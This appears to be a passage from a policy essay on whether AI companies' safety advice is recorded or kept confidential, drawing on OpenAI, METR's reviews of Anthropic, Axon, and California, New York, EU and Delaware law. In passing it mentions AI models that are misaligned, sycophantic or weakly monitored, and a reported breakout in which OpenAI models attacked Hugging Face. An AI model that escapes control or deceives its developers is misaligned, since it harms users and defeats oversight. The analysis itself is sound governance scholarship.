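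In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode but said it was still coming. The company said that it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. By 26 March it had shelved the feature indefinitely, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. The feature was still on hold when last reported.

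This reason is close to the council's first objection, so the advice may have had an effect after all. But OpenAI's own employees had also warned about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the displacement of real relationships. Investors were uneasy too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age checks were unreliable, and the Journal's report had made the argument public between the postponement and the hold. Any of these could have changed the executives' minds. A dated account of their reasons would at least show whether they had begun to reconsider before the council's objections reached the press.

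The case offers some support for the argument that privacy helps candour. All eight members told OpenAI, which had chosen them, that its plan was bad, one in words that few people would want in official minutes. They might have been equally blunt on the record, though, and a single meeting can't settle that. Their criticism also had no visible effect on OpenAI's plans for about two months.

### The disputed GPT-4 approvals and the WilmerHale inquiry

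The well-being council gave its advice directly to the company, but a board of directors often hears safety advice second-hand from the chief executive and has to trust that account. At OpenAI, some directors stopped trusting what the chief executive told them.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the breakdown in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on memos OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman. The staff included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found AI companies, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors took them as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his position.

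Two of the reported incidents involved safety review. In late 2022, before the release of GPT-4, Altman reportedly told directors that a safety panel had approved several of the model's features. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved some of those features. Around the same time, a director reportedly learned from an employee that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had released an early version of the model in India before the required safety review was complete.

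In the first incident, the panel had documented its decisions, and Toner, a director, had the authority to request the documents and compare them with what she had heard. Supporters of written records hope they will be used this way. If the panel had given its approvals orally, the dispute would have depended on whether Altman or the panel members remembered correctly. But the documents helped only because Toner asked for them, and they could not show why the two accounts differed. A chief executive might mislead his board, or he might misremember which of several features had cleared review.

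The India release would have been harder to discover from a file, because a review that has not happened produces no report. The board could have noticed the gap only by comparing a list of releases with a list of completed reviews. Instead, the board depended on an employee who knew about the release and was willing to mention it to a director.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as directors. Four days later it agreed to bring both men back. On 8 December a special committee of the reshaped board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and briefed the committee several times. Farrow and Marantz report that the firm delivered its findings orally and produced no written report. In March 2024 OpenAI published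 a summary of a few paragraphs when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the earlier board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the board had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

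That last finding and the story about GPT-4 could both be true. A director might consider every feature of the model safe and still lose confidence in a chief executive who misdescribed which ones had passed review. The inquiry was about people's conduct and their trust in one another. It did not assess GPT-4 technically, and it offers no evidence on whether the safety panel made good decisions.

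The summary doesn't establish whether WilmerHale examined the approvals. The lawyers considered "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the earlier board, a description that would cover the approvals but also many other complaints. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out on the day of publication that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or how it had led to the dismissal.

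OpenAI defended the inquiry as thorough and said it had informed the people who needed to decide. The special committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and many employees and current and former directors cooperated. The committee heard the findings before expressing full confidence in Altman and Brockman. On this view, it did not need a written report to decide. Oral findings also give opponents in a lawsuit less to use, and witnesses may speak more freely if they do not expect to be quoted.

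These are serious reasons, particularly for an inquiry into personal conduct, where a report could damage people over unproven allegations. But an oral briefing is of little use to people who were not there. OpenAI announced three new directors on the same day as the summary. Unless WilmerHale briefed them separately, they would have had to rely on colleagues' accounts of the evidence about the chief executive they were about to oversee. OpenAI's investors, employees and regulators were in an even weaker position.

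The 30,000 documents presumably still exist, so another investigator could in principle read them. A written report would have recorded which witnesses the lawyers believed, how they resolved conflicting accounts, and which complaints they thought serious. Without it, a reader can't tell whether WilmerHale never looked into the GPT-4 approvals, looked and found an innocent explanation, or found something worse and still thought dismissal unnecessary.

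The memos also have a weakness, because people who write memos to make a case against someone choose the incidents that support it. A routine log of what the chief executive told the board about safety approvals would have let directors judge whether the GPT-4 discrepancy was typical or a rare mistake.

When OpenAI published the summary, it also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns. The hotline might help an employee who learned of another release made before review, who would no longer need to approach a director in person. It would help less if a director doubted an executive's description of safety advice and wanted to see the original.

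### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section

In October 2026, three METR staff members publicly criticized Anthropic's safety case under their own names, with Anthropic's permission. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a section of the August Risk Report on misalignment, which occurs when an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. In that section, Anthropic presented its argument as eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. This layout lets a reviewer accept one claim, reject another and explain why.

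The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's review of the 2025 pilot report had gone further, drawing on additional evidence from Anthropic, and led to several revisions of both the company's report and the review itself. A reviewer who sees only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but will find it much harder to identify what evidence is missing.

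Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or training. Because capabilities keep growing, the conclusion could stop being true with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

The reviewers thought the conclusion of Anthropic's report was probably correct, but they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one.

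Advice of this kind is easy to misreport. An executive who heard it in a meeting could truthfully tell the board that METR agreed the risk was low, while leaving out most of what the board needed to know. Because the review is public and signed, directors can read the qualification themselves, and the reviewers can point to it if someone quotes only the reassuring part.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them in the internal version, the reviewers came to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions may have been justified on security grounds, but they made Anthropic look better. The public now knows the direction of the error but not its size, and cannot check whether METR read the examples too harshly, although Anthropic employees with access to the unredacted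 report could.

Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review. After hearing from the company, METR made small wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical text appear. An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers who know about it may soften a passage before the company sees it. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

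The review came too late to influence the August report, which Anthropic had already published. The review also does not show whether the company later improved its monitoring. Before the review appeared, Anthropic had announced much wider access for METR. Six METR researchers would receive company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jurkovic and colleagues mention this announcement in their review, so the review's publication cannot have prompted it, although Anthropic may have read a draft beforehand.

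An earlier review shows more of how reviewer and company influence each other, because readers can compare two versions of it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated assessment of a section in Anthropic's February report, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the versions. The updated review anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report accordingly, and promised another update if the revision contained anything that affected its opinion.

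The next review, in November, covered the danger of AI automating AI research. It shows that giving reviewers wider access does not always let the public see more. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an accompanying report, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

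Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for that estimate. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

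The roadmap argument is good because a redaction that slows a dangerous race may be worth some loss of scrutiny. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason counted. One sceptic of rapid AI acceleration complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the wider debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

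METR had little access in October and published everything it wrote. In November it had far more access, which probably made its judgement better informed, but the public could check much less of its central finding. Some critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and access for groups like METR still depends on company policy. METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low in both autumn reviews, so nobody has yet seen what METR or Anthropic would do if METR judged the risk from one of Anthropic's models to be high.

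### Axon's ethics board

METR's reviewers could publish because Anthropic let them. Axon's advisers could also resign. Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, and its AI Ethics Board consisted of 12 experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board was purely advisory but published its advice, so outsiders could compare the advice with what the company did. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members said they had influenced some of Axon's decisions for a time, such as keeping facial recognition out of its body cameras.

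In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where doing so might avoid a shooting by an officer. Members voted 8 to 4 against the trial, according to the resignation statement quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station armed drones in schools and other possible targets and surround these places with cameras that streamed live video.

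Members of Axon's ethics board knew beforehand about the company's announcement of a Taser-equipped drone and had "pleaded with the company to pull back", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, later told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith believed the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in a public debate about school safety. Within a week of the announcement, nine members resigned and published their reasons. In Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Axon halted the project at about the same time.

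Only eight members had opposed the trial, yet nine resigned. If the same 12 people were on the board throughout, at least one member who had supported a limited trial left over the larger plan, so the resignations were not just a protest by those who had opposed the trial. That member may have objected to drones in schools, to the company's failure to consult, or to both. Outsiders could infer from the published numbers that a supporter had resigned, without knowing how any individual had voted. A similar inference would be impossible in OpenAI's adult-mode case.

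Publicity did not make Axon take the advice. The company knew that its advisers published their views, yet it had rejected their recommendations before. This time it went ahead with its announcement over their pleas and stopped only amid a public row. Many people would have objected to armed drones in schools whatever the board had done, so it is hard to know how much the resignations mattered. Axon remained interested in drones after the halt, and by September 2023 The Markup was reporting that it had bought a military drone maker.

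By resigning, the nine members put their objection on record in a way that was hard to ignore, but they also lost whatever influence they would have had over Axon's next decision. They were outside experts and presumably had other work, whereas an employee on an internal safety committee would also give up a salary, and might reasonably decide to stay and argue in private. Axon's advisers were judging how the police should use a weapon, so they could explain their objection without revealing much secret information. Someone who resigned over a dangerous capability in an unreleased AI model might not be free to say what it was.

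### Which cases become public

All these cases involve disagreement, but confidential advice that companies follow mostly goes unreported, so the cases don't show how often companies ignore it. If a council privately persuades a company to drop a feature before anyone has announced it, no product disappears, nobody resigns, and reporters have little to investigate. The adult-mode advice became news because Altman had already announced the feature and someone later told the Journal what the council thought.

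A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose advisers at several companies warn against 100 plans, and the companies follow the advice 80 times and reject it 20 times. Reporters hear about 10 of the rejections, because frustrated advisers talk to them, but only 1 of the 80 cases where the company followed the advice. The public then knows of 11 cases, 10 of them rejections, so the rejection rate appears to be 91 percent when it is actually 20 percent.

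Secrecy can also hide failures. Some advisers whose warnings are not acted on will keep quiet out of loyalty, fear or legal duty, and nobody has a reason to look back at the advice if the product causes no visible harm. A company might reject far more advice than the press hears about. Outsiders don't know how often either kind of case comes to light, so they cannot correct for the distortion in the way the example might suggest.

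Companies sometimes reveal decisions to hold back, but they rarely publish the advice behind them. Before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the safety staff may have persuaded reluctant executives, or everyone may have agreed from the start. If the staff did persuade them, defenders of private advice would want to cite the case as a success.

METR's reviews are a partial exception, because METR and Anthropic arranged them with publication in mind, and they became public without a leak or a resignation. But the published reviews would not include any that Anthropic had vetoed or kept private, and those might well have the most alarming conclusions.

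## Laws that require records and laws that protect confidential discussion

The public learned what OpenAI's well-being council thought of adult mode because someone talked to a newspaper, and it could read METR's criticisms because Anthropic let METR publish them. A law can require records without depending on a leak or a company's permission. California, New York and the European Union now have such rules for developers of the most capable AI models, and companies have written frameworks to comply with them. The rules cover test results and the final reasons for decisions much more fully than the experts' discussion. Courts give companies some reasons to record that discussion and some reasons not to.

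### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

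The company must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but this does not require it to report their conclusions. For example, it could report that an outside firm tested the model for three weeks and omit the firm's advice to delay the release.

The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, but the company can design that review as it likes. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company whose advisers brief executives orally, with nobody taking notes, could probably comply by describing that arrangement honestly.

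State officials receive a little more information than the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries help because the company publishes no launch report for a model it never releases.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. An investigator could recover a warning that the company redacted, but this rule does not cover a warning that was never in the document.

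SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company announced that its experts considered a model safe, a dated note showing that half of them disagreed could help prove the statement misleading. Notes could also help an honest company show that it had relied on careful advice that turned out to be wrong. A company therefore benefits from good notes if it expects to follow its experts, but has a reason to avoid taking any if it expects to overrule them.

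Another part of the law, in California's Labor Code, gives safety staff a confidential channel. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's own channel is limited to breaches of company policy, but an expert can use the statutory channel to challenge a safety judgement if the danger is grave enough. The statutory channel would not have covered a tester's hunch that GPT-4o was too flattering, and members of an outside council cannot use it because they are not employees.

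### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the same kinds of framework and summaries as California's law, and the same five-year retention of redacted passages. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's section does not include that phrase.

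Companies will send their summaries about internal use to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must limit access to authorised staff, and the summaries are exempt from New York's public-records law, with no release date. This may make companies franker with the state, but they write the summaries themselves, so officials will learn of an internal disagreement only if the company mentions it.

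Incident reports have a similar limit. New York requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, but it need not say that someone had predicted the problem. The definition of such an incident is also narrow, so a breakout like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face might not count if it injured nobody, caused no catastrophic damage and involved no deception of the developer.

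New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to document its advisers' reasoning, the state can enforce that promise. Some companies may respond by promising less. However, the New York office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which no agency can do under California's section. It could therefore ask companies directly whether their safety reviewers objected to a release.

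### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover more of how a company reached its decision. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, or risks of large-scale harm. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused to sign.

Under the European Commission's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include a justification for accepting the model's risks, like the one OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, whether outside input informed the decision, and how input from independent evaluators informed it.

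This is the closest any of these rules comes to covering the experts' discussion. If a company ignored an evaluator's advice, the evaluator should be able to find some sign of that in the report, but there is no equivalent mention of internal experts. A scrupulous company would presumably disclose that its own safety group had voted against a release, but another could leave out the vote and describe only the meetings and approvals that led to its decision.

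The company must also attach any available reports by its independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators still control publication. Officials can then compare the company's account of the advice with the original, as Helen Toner did with the GPT-4 approvals. If an evaluator gave advice only orally, the company has no report to attach.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send without delay an interim version that gives the reasons for proceeding. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of what the model did, but they receive no comparable sample of the reviewers'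 discussions.

The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include open challenges to decisions and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A survey can measure candour without exposing anyone's advice. The surveys are only examples, though, so a company can show a healthy culture in other ways.

Companies must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to reduce risks, so most of the record is available to European officials but not to the public.

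### The White House accord's auditors

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

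The reporting line to the board is useful because the board committee should hear from the auditors without having to ask. But the auditors assess controls, and a company's controls could work as designed even while its executives overruled a sound objection from the company's experts.

The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance, according to the White House, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The published commitments also don't require anyone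 to release the auditors' findings.

The January standards concern the companies' controls, but there is still no common standard for the auditors. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, the accord names no government-appointed auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly objects that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main danger. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

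| Rule | What officials receive | What the public receives | Retention | Does it reach the experts' discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries about internal use; incident reports | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | Redacted text, five years | No |
| RAISE Act | The same, under seal | The same | Redacted text, five years | No, though new rules could |
| EU Code | Full Model Report, with available evaluators' reports | Summaries, when needed to reduce risks | Safety records, ten years | Partly, for outside evaluators |
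| White House accord | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Not specified | Only if an auditor looks at it |

### How lawsuits expose private notes

An opponent in court might ask for an adviser's notes even if no regulator does. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. These documents can include emails, chat messages and personal diaries.

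OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, experienced this in Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI, sued over its move away from being purely a nonprofit. His lawyers obtained private notes that Brockman had kept in 2017 while the founders argued about the organisation's future. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to a jury. In one, Brockman worried that if the founders professed commitment to the nonprofit and changed its form three months later, the commitment would have been a lie. OpenAI complained that Musk was quoting the notes selectively.

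The notes were about corporate structure, but an adviser who is unsure about a model might write in a similar way. People often use private notes to try out thoughts they later reject. In court, a tentative remark can look like a confession, especially if its author wrote it before any lawsuit. An honest adviser might keep such notes to think more clearly and later find a lawyer quoting only the most damaging lines.

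Some OpenAI employees have already avoided a Slack channel because they feared their words might end up in court, according to press reports quoted in a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter to Altman. The channel was about a proposed investment in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had a personal stake. If safety staff come to share that fear, they could write much less in channels like the one on GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Helion reports are better evidence than a general warning about candour because they describe people who stayed silent, though it is unclear from the reports how many did so or whether they raised their concerns elsewhere.

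Company lawyers have long planned for the possibility that internal records will have to be disclosed in litigation. The law firm Skadden tells boards that many of directors' frank comments are intentionally left out of formal minutes, and that AI transcription could record too much and discourage open discussion. Skadden mentions a Delaware case in which a chief executive asked a chatbot how to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. The court used the conversation as evidence of his motive and noted that some logs were missing.

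White & Case's *AI in the Boardroom* makes a similar argument about candour in Britain. In a 2024 poll of company lawyers and secretaries, respondents thought many directors would be uncomfortable if AI note-taking tools recorded their meetings. Their answers are informed opinion about how directors might feel, but don't show that directors said less when recorded. Law firms that defend companies also see more cases in which a document did damage than cases in which good notes prevented a dispute.

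Routine deletion is often lawful, but a company that expects litigation must preserve relevant records, including embarrassing ones. OpenAI already faces lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, so this duty probably covers much of what its staff wrote about GPT-4o. Lawyers can also question people under oath about advice they heard, so leaving it unwritten does not guarantee confidentiality.

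### What legal privilege protects

In the United States and Britain, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a safety expert asks the company's lawyer whether releasing a flawed model would be negligent, her message is probably privileged. A message telling the head of research that the model is unsafe probably isn't, even if she copies in a lawyer.

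A company can widen the protection by having its lawyers commission a safety review to help them advise on liability. The experts' findings may then be privileged, and the experts might write more bluntly than they would in an ordinary report. This helps a company that wants to know the truth before deciding what to do, but it helps a company that wants to hide the findings just as much, because a judge who respects the privilege will not normally be able to tell which the company intends.

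A company can also abuse privilege more crudely. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had trained employees to add a lawyer to sensitive messages and label them privileged, whether or not the employees needed legal advice. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records that they later conceded were not privileged. Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google also develops frontier AI models, and its staff could label a safety warning in the same way.

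Privilege also conflicts with outside review, because it depends on keeping the advice confidential. White & Case warn that a company can lose privilege by circulating advice beyond the people who need it. Board minutes that summarise legal advice are privileged, but minutes that go on to discuss its implications may not be. A company therefore has a reason to limit who sees the advice, and to withhold it from auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR already excludes privileged information from what employees may share.

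Legislatures have protected some safety reports in medicine and aviation from use in court. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such protection for AI advisers. New York's exemption from its public-records law keeps a journalist from getting a company's summary from the state, but it does not stop an injured user's lawyer from demanding the underlying notes from the company.

### When Delaware judges notice silence in the minutes

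OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and under Delaware law shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. These suits, called Caremark claims after a 1996 decision, are hard to win. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for receiving warnings or by knowingly ignoring warnings from such a system.

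Marchand v. Barnhill, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, made missing minutes a much greater legal risk for directors. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found no committee responsible for food safety and no regular time set aside to discuss it. Managers had received alarming reports about contamination, but the minutes contained no sign that these reports had reached the board. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable, but it let the lawsuit proceed because it could reasonably infer that they had made no effort to monitor food safety, the risk an ice-cream maker most needs to control.

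A Delaware judge reasoned similarly about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. A court could easily regard model safety as equally central to a company that sells AI models. The new state laws may strengthen such a claim, because Delaware judges are more willing to punish directors for ignoring legal duties than for taking business risks. Following a published safety framework is now a legal duty in California.

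However, proof that a board discussed safety can help directors in these cases without being a faithful account of the discussion. In 2015 a Delaware court dismissed a suit over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, although the defect had killed people and news of it had reached the board far too late. The company had a system for reporting risks, and the system's failure did not prove bad faith. Minutes recording that directors received a safety report, asked questions and discussed the answers could be enough to defeat a Caremark claim, even if they did not name the one director who wanted to stop the release.

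In March 2025 Delaware also narrowed what shareholders can inspect before suing. The amended section 220 of its corporation law lists the records they can normally demand, including minutes of board and committee meetings and materials given to directors in connection with their decisions. The list mostly excludes emails. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. To get other records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential.

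The change makes informal records harder for shareholders to get, at least until a lawsuit reaches discovery, and so makes formal records more important. Anthropic sends internal criticism of its Risk Reports to the board, so shareholders might be able to inspect that criticism if the board acted on a report. A recommendation by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that went no further than the chief executive would be much harder to get. A lawyer worried about shareholder inspection might therefore advise keeping written objections to a decision away from the directors who are supposed to oversee it.

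### American and EU government panels

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that include people from outside the government and give a federal agency collective advice. These groups must normally meet in public and keep detailed minutes that list who attended and accurately describe what they discussed and concluded. The minutes need not attribute each remark, but people attending a public meeting can hear who is speaking.

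An agency can close a meeting that would otherwise be public to protect matters such as trade secrets or national security. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee usually don't have to meet in public, so members can argue in private and bring an agreed text to the open session. Groups made up entirely of federal officials are also exempt from the open-meeting requirement. Stan reports that officials lead the AI task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines, and it would probably qualify for this exemption. The public received a statement of what the task force and the companies had agreed, but no account of the discussion.

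The Freedom of Information Act's fifth exemption also lets agencies withhold internal documents that officials write while working towards a decision, on the theory that people write more freely when drafts stay private. The Justice Department concluded in 1988 that the exemption generally does not cover papers prepared by or for an advisory committee, though it can cover privileged documents that an agency gives the committee. An outside advisory committee's written warning about an AI model would thus be easier to obtain than the same warning from the agency's own staff.

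In US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club (2021), the Supreme Court let agencies use the exemption to keep government biologists' draft opinions secret. The drafts had concluded that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water was likely to jeopardise protected species. Officials had then changed the rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. Private advice succeeded in one respect, since the experts objected and the plan changed. But the public could not judge from the drafts whether the changes met the objections. Since 2016, this protection has expired once a document is 25 years old.

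The EU has a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The AI Act requires the panel's members to keep the information they obtain confidential and to publish declarations of their interests, so the public can check which members might be biased without learning what those members were told. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the relevant facts and its reasons. Officials then have a written warning they can't easily deny receiving, though the Act does not require them to publish it.

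### Minutes of British, Irish and Welsh AI advisers

Britain's national advisers on AI have left minutes that anyone can read. In September 2023 the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), a government body for data and AI policy, met for the last time, two months before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The minutes list seven members who attended and one who sent apologies, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They attribute all the advice to "the Board", which told a visiting minister, Sir John Whittingdale, that it:

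> Raised concerns around the current framing of the AI Safety Summit

The board also thought the summit's framing might provoke a divisive response, and suggested that the government define "safety" more clearly. The minutes show what the advice was, who attended and that the minister heard it. Clark was absent, so he can be ruled out as the speaker. But the minutes don't show whether all seven members shared the concern or one raised it while the others kept quiet. They record that the minister thanked the members for their feedback, but not whether he agreed with it.

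Unattributed minutes like these work reasonably well for advice about a conference, but they would be less adequate for a decision on whether to release a dangerous model. An official would want to know whether the person who raised the concern was the board's only specialist in the subject, and a later investigator would want to know why the government had gone ahead.

A newer British panel publishes even less. The Responsible AI Advisory Panel of the Government Digital Service first met on 2 March 2026, and GDS (2026) published a summary two months later. The summary names a minister and the government's chief AI officer, who both spoke to the panel, but none of the panel's members. The meeting was mostly about priorities and ways of working, so there may have been little advice to record. If later summaries follow the same format, readers won't know which members attended or disagreed.

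Publication delays also vary. The AI Advisory Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* (2025), an Irish government page dated 2 May 2025, lists minutes of five meetings held in 2024, the earliest more than 15 months before that date. The Welsh Strategic AI Advisory Group (2025) has published sooner, between 18 days and three months after its meetings. Even that could be too slow to correct a minister who misreported the group's advice during a week of public argument.

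Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a British public body for fuller notes than its published minutes. Officials can refuse if they reasonably believe that disclosure would inhibit "the free and frank provision of advice", but they must weigh the public interest in releasing the notes.

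## What theory predicts about named and unnamed advice

British officials who withhold notes to protect free and frank advice predict that advisers would say less if outsiders could read their words. Economists have tried to work out when people would behave like this, mostly with career-concern models, in which an expert cares how able other people think she is. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, write that she might care because a reputation for expertise can lead to better jobs, or because she likes others to think her an expert.

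In the basic model, an expert gets a private clue about a fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether an AI system is dangerous. More able experts get more reliable clues. The expert then says or does something. Observers see some of what she said or did, and perhaps how things turned out, and revise their opinion of her ability. They never see the clue itself, so she can misreport it.

Observers are hard to fool for long, however, because they understand the expert's incentives and discount what she says. In Prat's (2005) model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, her average reputation stays where it started, whatever strategy observers expect of her. If she hides a clue to protect her reputation, the decision maker loses information and the expert gains nothing on average.

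### Why people prepare more when others are watching

The discipline effect comes from a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. An employer sees a worker's output, which depends on ability, effort and luck, but cannot tell how much each contributed. Good output raises his opinion of her ability and so her later pay, which gives her a reason to work harder. He expects the extra effort and allows for it, but she still has to make it, because if she did less than he expected, he would think her less able than she is.

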